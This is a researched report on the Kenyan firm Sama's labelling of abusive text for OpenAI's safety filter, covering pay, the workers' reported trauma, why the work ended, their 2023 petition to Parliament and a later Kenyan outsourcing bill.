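# Sama's data labelling for OpenAI in Kenya and the 2023 petition to Parliament

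## What did Sama's workers do for OpenAI, and why did the work end early?

Between November 2021 and March 2022, a few dozen workers at the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi read passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence and sorted them into categories for OpenAI, which later released the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI used the sorted passages to train a safety filter, a program that detects harmful text in a chatbot's output or training data. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo (2023) of TIME magazine reported that the workers had taken home less than two dollars an hour. That July, four of them petitioned Kenya's National Assembly for an investigation and new laws.

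Data labelling means sorting examples so that a machine-learning system can learn to recognise them. Newspapers often called the Sama workers who did this for OpenAI content moderators, a term that usually means people who decide whether users' posts stay on a platform. Sama had labellers for OpenAI and a much larger group of moderators for Facebook in Nairobi at the same time, and some reporters have confused the two groups.

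### Sama, and the trouble with GPT-3

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as Samasource, a non-profit that would give poor people paid digital work. In 2019 it became a for-profit company with the old non-profit as a shareholder. Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, noted that Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company and that its executives still liked to say "give work, not aid". According to an article that Longreads excerpted, Sama set up in Nairobi in 2015 and drew workers from the city's informal settlements, 500 of them from Kibera, one of the largest.

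Most of what Sama's workers did was harmless. When the BBC visited in 2018, employees were earning $9 a day marking pedestrians and street lights in driving videos, and some said the income had lifted them out of poverty, according to a 2023 BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Bill Mulinya and Richard Mathenge, who later led teams on the OpenAI project, started out labelling images like these for self-driving cars and similar systems.

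OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet. Perrigo wrote that hundreds of people reading full time would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. Other companies had already released chatbots without adequate safeguards. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within days of its launch in 2016, and the South Korean bot Lee Luda produced hate speech in 2021. The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed the Nairobi labellers for her book *Empire of AI*, adds a commercial reason for preventing such remarks. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said that OpenAI was trying to sell its models more widely and saw that a model abusing its users would be a public-relations crisis.

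A program that could recognise abuse would do the reading that people could not, but people first had to label examples of abuse to train it.

### From passage to filter

From November 2021, OpenAI chose tens of thousands of text passages and sent them to Sama in regular deliveries. Some came from the most disturbing parts of the web. Others came from OpenAI's models, which its researchers had prompted to write harmful text so that the labellers would see a wider range of it. In *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast that Hao reported, Bill Mulinya and his colleagues said that they did not know at first that OpenAI was the client, or where the passages came from.

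In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI described how the company built a filter of this kind, including how it produced artificial examples. For subjects with almost no data, such as self-harm, they wrote GPT-3 templates with slots for the topic, narrator, type of text and quality of spelling, and filled the slots at random to get variety.

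A labeller read each passage and assigned it to a category. The published scheme has five, three of them graded by severity:

| Category | Levels the filter should catch | Level it should let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | S3: involves minors; S2: acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: medical or educational |
| Hateful | H2: threats or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0: neutral mention of a group, or hate speech quoted for comment |
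| Violence | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats or support | V0: neutral description in context |
| Self-harm | one level | none |
| Harassment | one level | none |

Markov and colleagues don't name a labelling company, so the link between this scheme and Nairobi is an inference, though a good one. Sama's three teams worked on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which match the scheme's three graded categories. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Mathenge listed his team's options as child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content, among others. These nearly match the sexual row of the table. Mulinya also remembered a subcategory for incest, so the labellers may have used a more detailed version than the published one.

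The sorting was harder than the table makes it look. In early March 2022, a Sama labeller read an explicit story, taken from an erotica website, in which a character does not consent at first but later appears to respond willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo, who saw the document, found no reply in it, and OpenAI declined to comment. A labeller would choose S2 based on the opening, since the act is a crime, but might choose S1 based on the later part. An assault is still an assault whatever the victim does afterwards, which favours S2. But the published definitions give no rule for passages that change midway, and labellers have to read to the end to discover the problem.

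OpenAI held regular calibration sessions for such cases, according to Markov and colleagues. Its auditors and the outside labellers went over passages they disagreed on, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions with more examples. To check quality, auditors looked at 10 passages that labellers had marked as harmful in each category and 10 that the filter rated as more likely harmful than not. They did not pick passages at random because harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, so a labeller who marked everything as safe would have scored well.

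Markov and colleagues then trained a small GPT model further on the labelled passages to estimate the probability that a new text belonged to each of eight classes: the five categories and the severe levels S3, H2 and V2. This differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to give the kind they prefer. TheWrap describes Mathenge's work that way, but Perrigo's account and OpenAI's statement to him both describe a separate detector.

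In 2022 OpenAI had no cheap substitute for people reading the text used to train its filters. Markov and colleagues trained filters on three growing sets of data and scored them from 0 to 1 on how well they picked out harmful passages in real customer traffic. With about 90,000 public examples, some of them labelled by OpenAI's own labellers, the filter scored 0.417 on hateful text. Adding 69,000 artificial examples that the researchers had curated raised the score to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled passages from customer traffic raised it to 0.843. For self-harm the three scores were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621. Some of the last increase came from training on the same kind of text as the test, regardless of who labelled it. But the researchers also tried a large set of machine-written examples that took their labels from the prompts, with no person reading them, and the filter got worse.

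The method also affected what the labellers read. When the researchers drew passages from customer traffic at random, 3.4 per cent were harmful. When they used an early version of the filter to select passages that it rated as harmful or could not classify with confidence, and mixed in some random ones, the share was about 40 per cent. This made each hour of labelling far more useful to OpenAI but also exposed labellers to far more harmful text. Whether OpenAI chose Sama's passages this way is not public, but the labellers' descriptions of their days suggest that at least as large a share of what they read was harmful.

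OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a detector that it eventually built into ChatGPT to stop harmful text before users saw it. OpenAI also said the work had helped it remove harmful text from training data, so that later models would learn less of it. Both uses were mainly for English. Only about 5 per cent of the training samples in the paper were in other languages, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the detector in those languages. Hao pointed out that a Nairobi labeller who wrote to ChatGPT in Swahili would have had less protection from harmful text than an English speaker.

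The paper discusses the labellers only in one short paragraph and a line of thanks. It says they worked under unnamed "data vendors", who chose them for their skill and willingness. According to the paper, counsellors vetted them and explained the risks before they agreed to start, they had access to mental health support, and they could leave the work at any time. It does not give their country, number or pay. The four petitioners told Parliament that their contracts did not adequately describe the job, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. If Sama was one of the vendors the paper refers to, at least one of the accounts is wrong about some of the workers.

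### The contracts and the number of workers

Perrigo, who read the contracts or documents describing them, reported that OpenAI signed three with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI agreed to pay $12.50 for each hour of work, several times what the labellers took home. Around three dozen workers formed three teams. Most were "agents", who did the basic labelling, and more senior quality analysts checked their work. Three employees said Sama expected workers to label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. The passages grew from a sentence or two to five or six paragraphs, according to the Wall Street Journal, and some ran to well over 1,000 words.

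These figures are hard to reconcile. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours, which three dozen people on nine-hour shifts would work in about ten weeks. Yet the contracts were meant to last a year, and the labelling went on for four or five months without using up the money. Both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, and OpenAI valued the partnership at about $150,000. Perhaps the teams started small, or the labellers spent only part of their time on OpenAI's text. Sama may also have billed for fewer hours than its staff spent at work; it said the $12.50 covered the quality analysts and team leaders as well as the agents.

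The Wall Street Journal put the headcount at "about 50", and reference works give exactly 51, citing Niamh Rowe's August 2023 report in the Guardian. The gap between three dozen and 51 could come from counting supervisors, or people who joined and left during the project, but nobody has published a staff list that would settle it. Quartz's *Open AI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT then sacked them* (2023) gives a figure of 200, which looks like a mistake. It matches the number of jobs Sama cut in January 2023, when it gave up its Facebook contract.

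### February 2022

The work ended soon after Sama began a pilot in February 2022 for a separate OpenAI project, to collect sexual and violent images for the company. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images that month, and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. Some of the images carried C4, OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse images, which are illegal to possess in the United States. Others carried labels for sexual violence, bestiality and graphic injury.

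On 14 February TIME published Perrigo's investigation of Sama's work for Facebook in Nairobi, where nearly 200 moderators screened videos of killings and abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. On 17 February Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." The human resources team told the labellers late that month. At the start of March, two weeks after the investigation, Sama raised its Facebook moderators' pay by 30 to 50 per cent (Perrigo, 2022, *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*). Sama delivered its last batch of labelled text to OpenAI in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

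Sama says it ended the work early because of the images. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that the agreement for the pilot had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after work had begun. By Sama's account, the team in East Africa objected, and Sama immediately stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end its other work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. Sama's later explanations were vaguer. By July 2023 a spokeswoman was citing a dispute over a related project, and in August Sama told the BBC that staff had objected to image requests outside the contract. In May 2024 it told Wangari (2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*) only that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". These explanations don't contradict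 each other, but "pilot project" is an odd description of three contracts and several months of deliveries.

Managers instead told four labellers that TIME's report on the Facebook moderators had prompted the decision. Perrigo saw internal messages from the same days showing Sama executives trying to limit the damage. A Lufthansa subsidiary had asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from Sama's website, and it later ended the relationship.

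The dates fit both explanations, and neither is enough alone. Sama decided to drop OpenAI only three days after a damaging article, which favours publicity. Yet the article did not name OpenAI, and Perrigo said in CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, that he learned of the OpenAI contract only after the Facebook story came out. If publicity was the reason, Sama dropped OpenAI for fear of a second story but kept moderating for Facebook for another year, under the $3.9 million contract that had caused the first. The images gave Sama a reason to drop OpenAI in particular, but they explain less well why it also ended the text labelling. The labellers had been reading descriptions of child abuse since November without Sama cancelling anything, and "immediately" does not fit well with a sample that Sama had already collected, coded and billed.

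The date when the East African staff raised their objection is missing, and would help a great deal in explaining why the work ended early. If they objected before 14 February, Sama's account is much more credible. If they objected after that date, managers already under scrutiny may have seen the images as a second scandal, this time with criminal liability, and decided that a $200,000 contract was not worth the risk. On the present evidence, some mixture of the two motives seems most likely.

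OpenAI denies having wanted the illegal material. It confirmed to Perrigo that it had received the 1,400 images and that they included the C4 category, but said that it had never intended anyone to collect such content, that its filters did not need it, and that it instructs its own employees to avoid it. It blamed a miscommunication, and said that once it understood this it did not open the images and so could not confirm what they showed. OpenAI could have known that the batch included C4 without opening the images if Sama had assigned the codes and OpenAI was relying on them. OpenAI's statements do not establish what the "additional instructions" said, and neither company has published them.

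OpenAI has also explained the end of the work without mentioning the images. A spokesperson told TheWrap that OpenAI had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama had then said it was leaving content moderation. This is hard to accept as an account of what happened in February 2022, because Sama did not announce that it was leaving until eleven months later. The spokesperson may have been describing a later exchange.

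### What the labellers lost, and Sama's exit

Managers told the labellers that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them told Perrigo. Most of the three dozen moved to other projects at Sama and lost their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, a large cut for an agent on a basic salary of about $170 a month. Others lost their jobs.

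The petition's four signatories gave a harsher account, writing that the abrupt ending had sent the workers home when they were already ill. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* reported their claim that Sama let them go without paying everything it owed. But according to the Wall Street Journal, three of the four had stayed at Sama in other work until late 2022. The signatories may have been writing on behalf of the colleagues whom Sama did dismiss, or conflating the end of the project with the end of their own employment. The claim about unpaid dues is separate, and the published accounts do not give an amount.

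Sama announced on 10 January 2023, eight days before Perrigo's article on OpenAI appeared, that it would give up the rest of its sensitive work. It would not renew the Facebook contract, and by March it would stop all content moderation and language work to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. The decision eliminated about 200 jobs, or 3 per cent of its staff, according to Context. Sama blamed the "current economic climate", TIME reported. By then, the former moderator Daniel Motaung had also sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya.

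Gonzalez was franker with the BBC that August. She said that moderation had never made up more than 4 per cent of Sama's business, and that she would not have accepted it if she had known how much energy it would take from the rest. She counted the OpenAI labelling as another form of moderation and said that Sama would not do such work again. In November 2026 Sama announced that it was liquidating.

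## What were the workers paid, and what harm did they report?

Most of the public evidence on the labellers' pay comes from one article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). It drew on hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four labellers who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Pay is the best documented of the disputed points because of the payslips. Perrigo also reported what the four labellers told him about quotas and counselling, but Sama contradicted them. Other labellers later spoke under their own names, including the team leader Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on his team.

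| | Workers | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 (payslips and interviews) | $1.46 to $3.74 | Paid Sama $12.50 and left wages to it |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 (three workers); up to 700 (Okinyi) | 70 | Set no targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful (four workers); none (the petition) | Individual and group sessions at any time | Understood that Sama offered one-to-one sessions |

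### What a junior labeller earned

Three employees told Perrigo that agents, the junior labellers, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They also received the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo reported that agents took home at least $1.32 an hour, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts could earn up to $2 an hour.

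Salary and bonus together come to about $240 a month, or $1.27 an hour before tax over 21 nine-hour shifts. That is slightly less than Perrigo's minimum after tax, so his figure probably leaves out unpaid breaks or includes some commission. The salary alone comes to about 90 cents an hour, which may be why Mathenge told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less. Naftali Wambalo, another former Sama worker, said in Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions* that his $2 an hour was before tax, though the job he described was labelling people, objects and places.

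Sama's pay figures are hard to reconcile. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that workers could take home between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. The same month, Sama told Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month ($210 to $323), a statement quoted in Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. Over the same 21 shifts, that is $1.11 to $1.71 an hour, while someone on $3.74 an hour would have earned about $700 a month. Perhaps only the hourly range included team leaders. Either way, Sama's lowest monthly salary falls between an agent's basic pay and basic pay plus bonus, so the two sides are closer on junior pay than the ranges suggest.

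The gap between these wages and the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama drew more criticism than any other figure. An agent took home about 11 cents of each dollar OpenAI paid. Sama replied that the rate covered "all costs", including infrastructure, benefits and supervisors' pay. Those are real costs, but without a breakdown nobody outside Sama can tell how much of the rest was profit.

Neither company priced the work by the passage, but the hourly rates and quotas give an estimate, which varies more than threefold depending on which quota is right. At $1.32 an hour, an agent earned about 17 cents a passage at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, and about 5 cents at 250. Sama received about $1.61 a passage at the lower quota and 45 cents at the higher, assuming that OpenAI paid for every hour of the shift. The $70 bonus was worth between 1 and 5 cents a passage.

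### Was it too little?

Kenya has no universal minimum wage. Perrigo compared the labellers with receptionists in Nairobi, whose minimum at the time was $1.52 an hour. Agents took home $1.32 to $1.44. But minimum wages normally apply to pay before tax, so an agent who exceeded every target may have earned about as much as the lowest-paid receptionist. An agent who took home $1.32 probably earned less.

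Sama told Quartz that its pay was more than double the Kenyan minimum. This is true of its lowest salary only if the minimum is below 13,300 shillings a month. A full-time month at the receptionist's rate comes to more than twice that amount, so Sama must have been using the minimum for a much lower grade of job. Sama also said that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour, which is more than 25 times the hourly value of the salaries it was describing. Prices are lower in Kenya than in America, but the difference is far smaller than that.

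In the same statement, Sama said it paid well above a living wage, which is enough for a basic but decent standard of living. But after researchers visited a few months later, *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) reported that Sama used its own living-wage figure as a guideline and that actual wages could be substantially below it. In September 2023 Sama raised basic salaries to that figure, giving about 4,000 workers increases of up to 15 per cent. Sama's earlier claim may have counted bonuses, but the OpenAI labellers' bonus ended with the project.

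By August 2025 Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month. Fairwork (2025) found that this was still below independent estimates of a living wage, because Sama left workers' dependants out of its calculation of food costs. An OpenAI agent's basic salary in early 2022 was about a third less than Sama's 2025 minimum. Kenyan prices rose in between, so an agent who received the bonus may have reached the equivalent standard for 2022, but an agent on basic pay alone is unlikely to have done so.

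The pay looks less unusual when compared with similar work in the region. Sama's Facebook moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour, and Condia reported that moderators employed by Majorel to screen TikTok videos in the Middle East and North Africa earned less than $3. Sama said it paid almost double what other moderation firms in East Africa did. Some AI companies now set much higher minimums. Anthropic, for example, told AFP that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers, which is more than OpenAI paid Sama for an hour of labelling, including overheads.

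Gonzalez, Sama's chief executive, has defended the jobs by pointing to the lack of alternatives. In TechTarget's *Sama responds to AI data labeling criticism*, she said that it would be "amazing" if there were enough jobs for people to take or leave them, but that there were not. Mathenge partly agreed, telling TheWrap that finding work during the pandemic was "a blessing in itself" and that weighing up the drawbacks first would have been a luxury. People accepted the wage because jobs were scarce, but that scarcity also left them with little power to ask for more when the material turned out to be worse than they had expected.

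### Quotas and counselling

Perrigo cited no document for either side's number, 70 passages a shift or 250. Mathenge gave a higher figure, telling Wangari that his team had to get through 250 to 350 "pages" a day, and Okinyi told the Guardian in August 2023 that he read up to 700 passages.

Reading speed limits how many passages of a given length a labeller could read in a shift. Nine hours without a break would allow nearly eight minutes per passage for 70 passages, about two minutes for 250, and 46 seconds for 700. At an ordinary pace of around 240 words a minute, a labeller could read 250 passages only if they averaged about 500 words or fewer, and 700 only if they averaged under 200. The passages grew longer as the project went on, so the quota may have been high at the start and lower later. Okinyi may also have been able to skim, because his job was to check labels that agents had already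 assigned. Sama's figure is believable for the longest passages, and the workers' figures are believable for the shorter ones.

The four labellers whom Perrigo interviewed had a right to see "wellness" counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to work faster made them rare. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions "incorrect" and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

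Both accounts could be partly true, since workers may have had a right to counselling but fallen behind if they used it. The accounts directly contradict each other on whether requests were refused, which appointment records would settle. The petitioners went further than Perrigo's interviewees, saying that the labellers did the work "with no psychological support". But Mathenge, who signed the petition, told TheWrap that a counsellor did come at some point. Mathenge thought the counsellor was unqualified and said the man asked questions such as "What is your name?" Taken literally, the petition's claim is overstated, though the petitioners may have meant that the support was worthless.

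OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that labellers could refuse any work without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Neither company described how the limit worked. If refusing meant losing the explicit-content bonus, an agent would have lost nearly 30 per cent of their combined salary and bonus.

### What the labellers said it did to them

All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading about a man abusing an animal in front of a child. He said he read such passages all week and by Friday could not stop picturing them. Kings Korodi, another former labeller, told Wangari that he began dreaming about what he read, woke in the night to pray, and bought whatever antidepressants he could afford. Mathenge said that when he came home and saw children running around, he imagined the passages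 happening to them. He also saw his team become withdrawn and reluctant to come to work.

Okinyi described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He said his wife saw him change and eventually left him. He told TheWrap that he was glad to see ChatGPT succeed, but that "making it safe destroyed my family. It destroyed my mental health." Mathenge said that he and his colleagues were still proud of the work.

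These accounts are good evidence that the people who gave them suffered, but weaker evidence of the cause. The labellers were also living through a pandemic on low pay and insecure contracts, any of which can cause insomnia and anxiety, and nobody measured their health before they started. Those who spoke to reporters may have been the worst affected, and the petitioners were arguing a case. Recurring visions or dreams of a scene that a labeller read at work point to the reading much more clearly than general distress does, because poverty does not explain their content. It is harder to judge why Okinyi's marriage failed, since marriages fail for many reasons and only his account is public.

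### Clinical evidence

None of the labellers has published a medical assessment, so the closest evidence comes from people in similar jobs, Sama's Facebook moderators in Nairobi, who sued Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants for the lawsuit and classed 81 per cent as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to Stockwell (2024) in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. In an affidavit excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he said many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating.

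A clinician's diagnosis is stronger evidence than an interview with a reporter, but the moderators volunteered for assessment and were seeking compensation for the condition Kanyanya was looking for. Even if none of the 41 others had severe PTSD, the share among all the claimants would be about 63 per cent, which is very high. However, the moderators had watched videos of killings and abuse, some of them for years, whereas the OpenAI labellers read text for five months at most.

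The rates are lower outside litigation. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. On a ten-question measure of distress, 24 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe range, but most of the 160 saw distressing material less than once a day. The 46 who saw it daily are a better comparison with the labellers. They scored nearly five points higher on the 40-point scale than those who saw it less than monthly, and reported more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering.

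Spence and DeMarco questioned each moderator only once, so they could not show that the material caused the distress. People who are already distressed may find more of what they see upsetting. Not all the moderators reported harm, and 16 of the 46 scored in the healthy-to-low range. Those who used the company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma but no less general distress, so better counselling in Nairobi might have helped with the trauma but not the general distress.

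It is less clear whether reading distressing material does as much damage as watching it. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, a paper about analysts who are exposed to such material indirectly, cites a study in which forensic laboratory staff reported less secondary stress than colleagues who went to crime scenes, though both groups had moderate levels. The paper identifies no other study of how common secondary stress is among professionals with only indirect exposure. By analogy, the labellers' risk was probably lower than the Facebook moderators', but still real. Caroline Gichie, a clinical psychologist whom Wangari interviewed, said that many days of distressing content can cause PTSD and that a person's ways of coping affect whether the full disorder develops.

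### Fairwork's assessments of Sama

Fairwork, a project based at the Oxford Internet Institute, was the only outside group to examine Sama's workplaces in detail. It scores companies out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation, and awards points only where it finds enough evidence. Sama invited the first assessment in early 2023 but did not fund it and could not veto the findings.

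In April and May 2023, Cant and colleagues visited two Sama offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda. They held 46 interviews with managers and workers, finding some of the workers through Sama and others without its knowledge. At first they could not award Sama any of Fairwork's 10 points. Workers described unpaid overtime to meet targets, contracts of one or three months that managers could decline to renew, sexual harassment, and a "culture of fear". They also reported depression, burnout and secondary traumatic stress. After seeing these findings in August, Sama made or promised 24 changes, and Fairwork gave it 5 out of 10.

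Fairwork's second assessment, completed in October 2025, gave Sama a score of 3. Sama did not let the researchers into its offices or allow a company-wide survey, so they recruited 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and social media. They could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes. Fairwork found some improvements but no longer gave points for promises that had not yet changed anything in practice, so the lower score does not mean that conditions had worsened.

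Both assessments came after the OpenAI project and after Sama's exit from content moderation, so they are only indirect evidence about the labellers. They are most relevant to the disputes over hours and counselling. In 2025 workers said that time spent meeting targets or attending wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours, and Sama then changed its overtime policy to count that time. If the OpenAI teams worked under the same practice, their real hourly pay was lower than it appears from the payslips, and they may have attended counselling in unpaid time. Sama's senior managers told Cant and colleagues in 2023 that they did not know one-month contracts were widespread. Managers so removed from daily work could also have believed that therapists were available at any time while a team leader in Nairobi was turning down requests to see them.

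## What did the petition ask of Parliament, and what came of it?

Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, all former Sama workers, signed the July 2023 petition on behalf of the OpenAI teams. Their lawyer was Mercy Mutemi, who also represents Facebook moderators in lawsuits against Meta. Foxglove, a British group that campaigns against abuses by technology companies, supported the petitioners.

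The four were asking legislators to act, but some reports treated the petition as a lawsuit, and Citizen Digital attributed its quotations to "court documents". The mistake is easy to make because Kenyan lawyers also call a lawsuit over constitutional rights a "petition".

### The requests

The petitioners objected to Sama and to outsourcing itself, which they said American technology companies used "to export harmful and dangerous work to Kenyan youth". They asked the Public Petitions Committee, which considers most citizens' petitions to the National Assembly, to investigate Sama and the other firms in Kenya that moderate content or do AI work for companies such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also wanted the committee to examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected these firms' workers, and they wanted firms that had contributed to exploitation to lose their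 licences.

The petition also asked Parliament to pass legislation regulating the outsourcing of harmful technology work and to amend the Employment Act to protect people hired through outsourcing agreements. The proposed changes to occupational health law would recognise exposure to harmful content as a hazard, as noise and chemicals already are.

The health amendment would probably have changed a labeller's working day the most. Sama said it offered counselling, but workers who found it inadequate could only complain to their managers. If the law had treated reading harmful text as a hazard, a government inspector could have asked Sama how it limited exposure and whether it had refused requests for counselling. Withdrawing licences would have punished Sama but not OpenAI, which could have bought its labels in another country. Citizen Digital's account of the requests does not mention compensation.

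Both companies had already answered the main allegations in January 2023. Sama defended its pay and counselling in its reply to Perrigo, and OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for both. If OpenAI was right, Sama alone was responsible for the labellers, an arrangement the petitioners wanted Parliament to change.

### How a petition reaches the committee

Article 119 of Kenya's constitution gives anyone the right to petition Parliament on a matter within its authority. A member can present the petition, or the Speaker can report it to the House. *The Hansard* (2024), the National Assembly's official record of debates, shows how this worked for an unrelated petition about irrigation. The Deputy Speaker summarised the request and told members that the petition was within the House's authority and that no court or other legal body was considering the same matters. She then sent it to the Public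 Petitions Committee, which had to report its findings to the House and the petitioner.

The committee usually has about three months to report, but it often takes far longer. The House can then debate the report and vote to adopt it. Adoption means members accept the committee's report, which may recommend something quite different from what the petitioner wanted.

The rule about courts may have been an obstacle for the labellers. When they filed their petition, Facebook moderators were already suing Sama and Meta over working conditions and dismissals in Nairobi, and the petition asked for an investigation of both Sama and the firms that worked for Meta. The Speaker could have decided that part of the petition was already before a court. The labellers could have replied that none of those lawsuits concerned OpenAI, and that no court could amend the Employment Act. There is no public evidence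 that either side made these arguments.

### Missing from the list

The Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions with their status as of 20 August 2026, but the labellers' petition is not among them. The list includes 54 petitions numbered in 2023, and only two of those were still pending. It also includes withdrawn petitions, so a withdrawal after presentation would not normally explain the absence.

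The most likely explanation for the petition's absence from the list is that it never formally reached the House. But the list is unreliable: it omits 29 of the numbers from 1 to 82 for 2023 and gives number 82 to two petitions. Numbers 37, 38, 39 and 42 are among those missing. The petitions numbered just before and after them reached the House between late June and mid-August, so one of those numbers would fit a petition filed in July. If the labellers' petition had a number, the Speaker's office may have received it and then held it back, or a clerk may have left it off the list. Its absence also doesn't show that anyone rejected it.

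Other petitions about technology or working conditions did get through:

| Petition | Reached the House | Committee reported | House adopted the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI labellers | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ban on TikTok | 15 August 2023 | 25 September 2024 | 18 February 2026 |
| Law creating a robotics and AI society | 30 November 2023 | 3 December 2025 | Not listed |
| Unfair dismissals at a flower farm | 5 December 2023 | 23 April 2025 | Not listed |
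| Protection for app-based motorcycle riders | 18 September 2024 | 20 February 2025 | 2 April 2025 |

Bob Ndolo, the head of a consultancy, submitted the TikTok petition, which reached the House about a month after the labellers announced theirs. The committee reported ten months late, and the House took almost 17 more months to adopt the report. At the same speed, the labellers' petition would not have reached a vote until 2026.

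The motorcycle riders' case is closer to the data labellers', because the riders also worked for technology companies without clear legal protection and asked Parliament to provide it. The transport committee took up their petition, and the House adopted the committee's report less than seven months after receiving the petition. Parliament was therefore willing to consider technology workers' rights, at least when the request did not involve a foreign company's contractors.

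### A bill that went the other way

The government's proposal on outsourcing was nearly the opposite of what the labellers had asked for. In September 2024 Kenya's Ministry of Trade, Investments and Industry invited the public to suggest ways to attract private investment and make it less risky, according to its *Explainer of the Proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024). *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) describes the resulting bill as mainly about banking, microfinance and industrial regulation. But labour leaders objected to clauses 10, 11 and 12, which they said would shield multinational technology companies from accountability to Kenyan workers.

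President William Ruto linked the bill directly to Sama in December 2024, when he told a town hall meeting in Nairobi that the company had come to him about the lawsuits against it. According to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*, he said that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". He also said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because Kenyans were giving it trouble. He was wrong that the law had changed, since the bill was still before the National Assembly in July 2026.

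It was also unclear whom the bill would protect. Ruto promised to protect Sama, and in December 2025 Fairwork warned that the bill could limit the liability of outsourcing firms. But the version that members approved in August 2026 makes those firms answerable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, the Italian version of an investigation by the newspaper The Continent, concluded that this gives Sama no advantage but in effect frees Meta, and any other company that outsources work to Kenya, from legal responsibility. Under such a rule, a worker who labelled data for OpenAI through Sama could sue Sama but not OpenAI.

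The case for the bill is that it would protect jobs. *Kenya*, part of a series on technology lobbying by the Dutch research group SOMO, says that creating technology jobs is central to the government's strategy. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* summarised the argument that if courts hold clients liable for what happens at their contractors, foreign companies will find Kenya less attractive and take the work elsewhere. The threat is credible for labelling, which needs little more than computers, an internet connection and people who can read the language. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were small, so a serious risk of litigation could easily have outweighed the savings from having the work done in Nairobi.

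Supporters of client liability expect it to raise standards. An outsourcing firm that competes on price has a reason to spend less on counselling and supervision, and its client has little reason to object if the firm bears all the legal risk. A client that might have to compensate an injured worker would have more reason to check working conditions. The approved version leaves workers with a claim against the contractor, which is adequate only if the contractor can pay.

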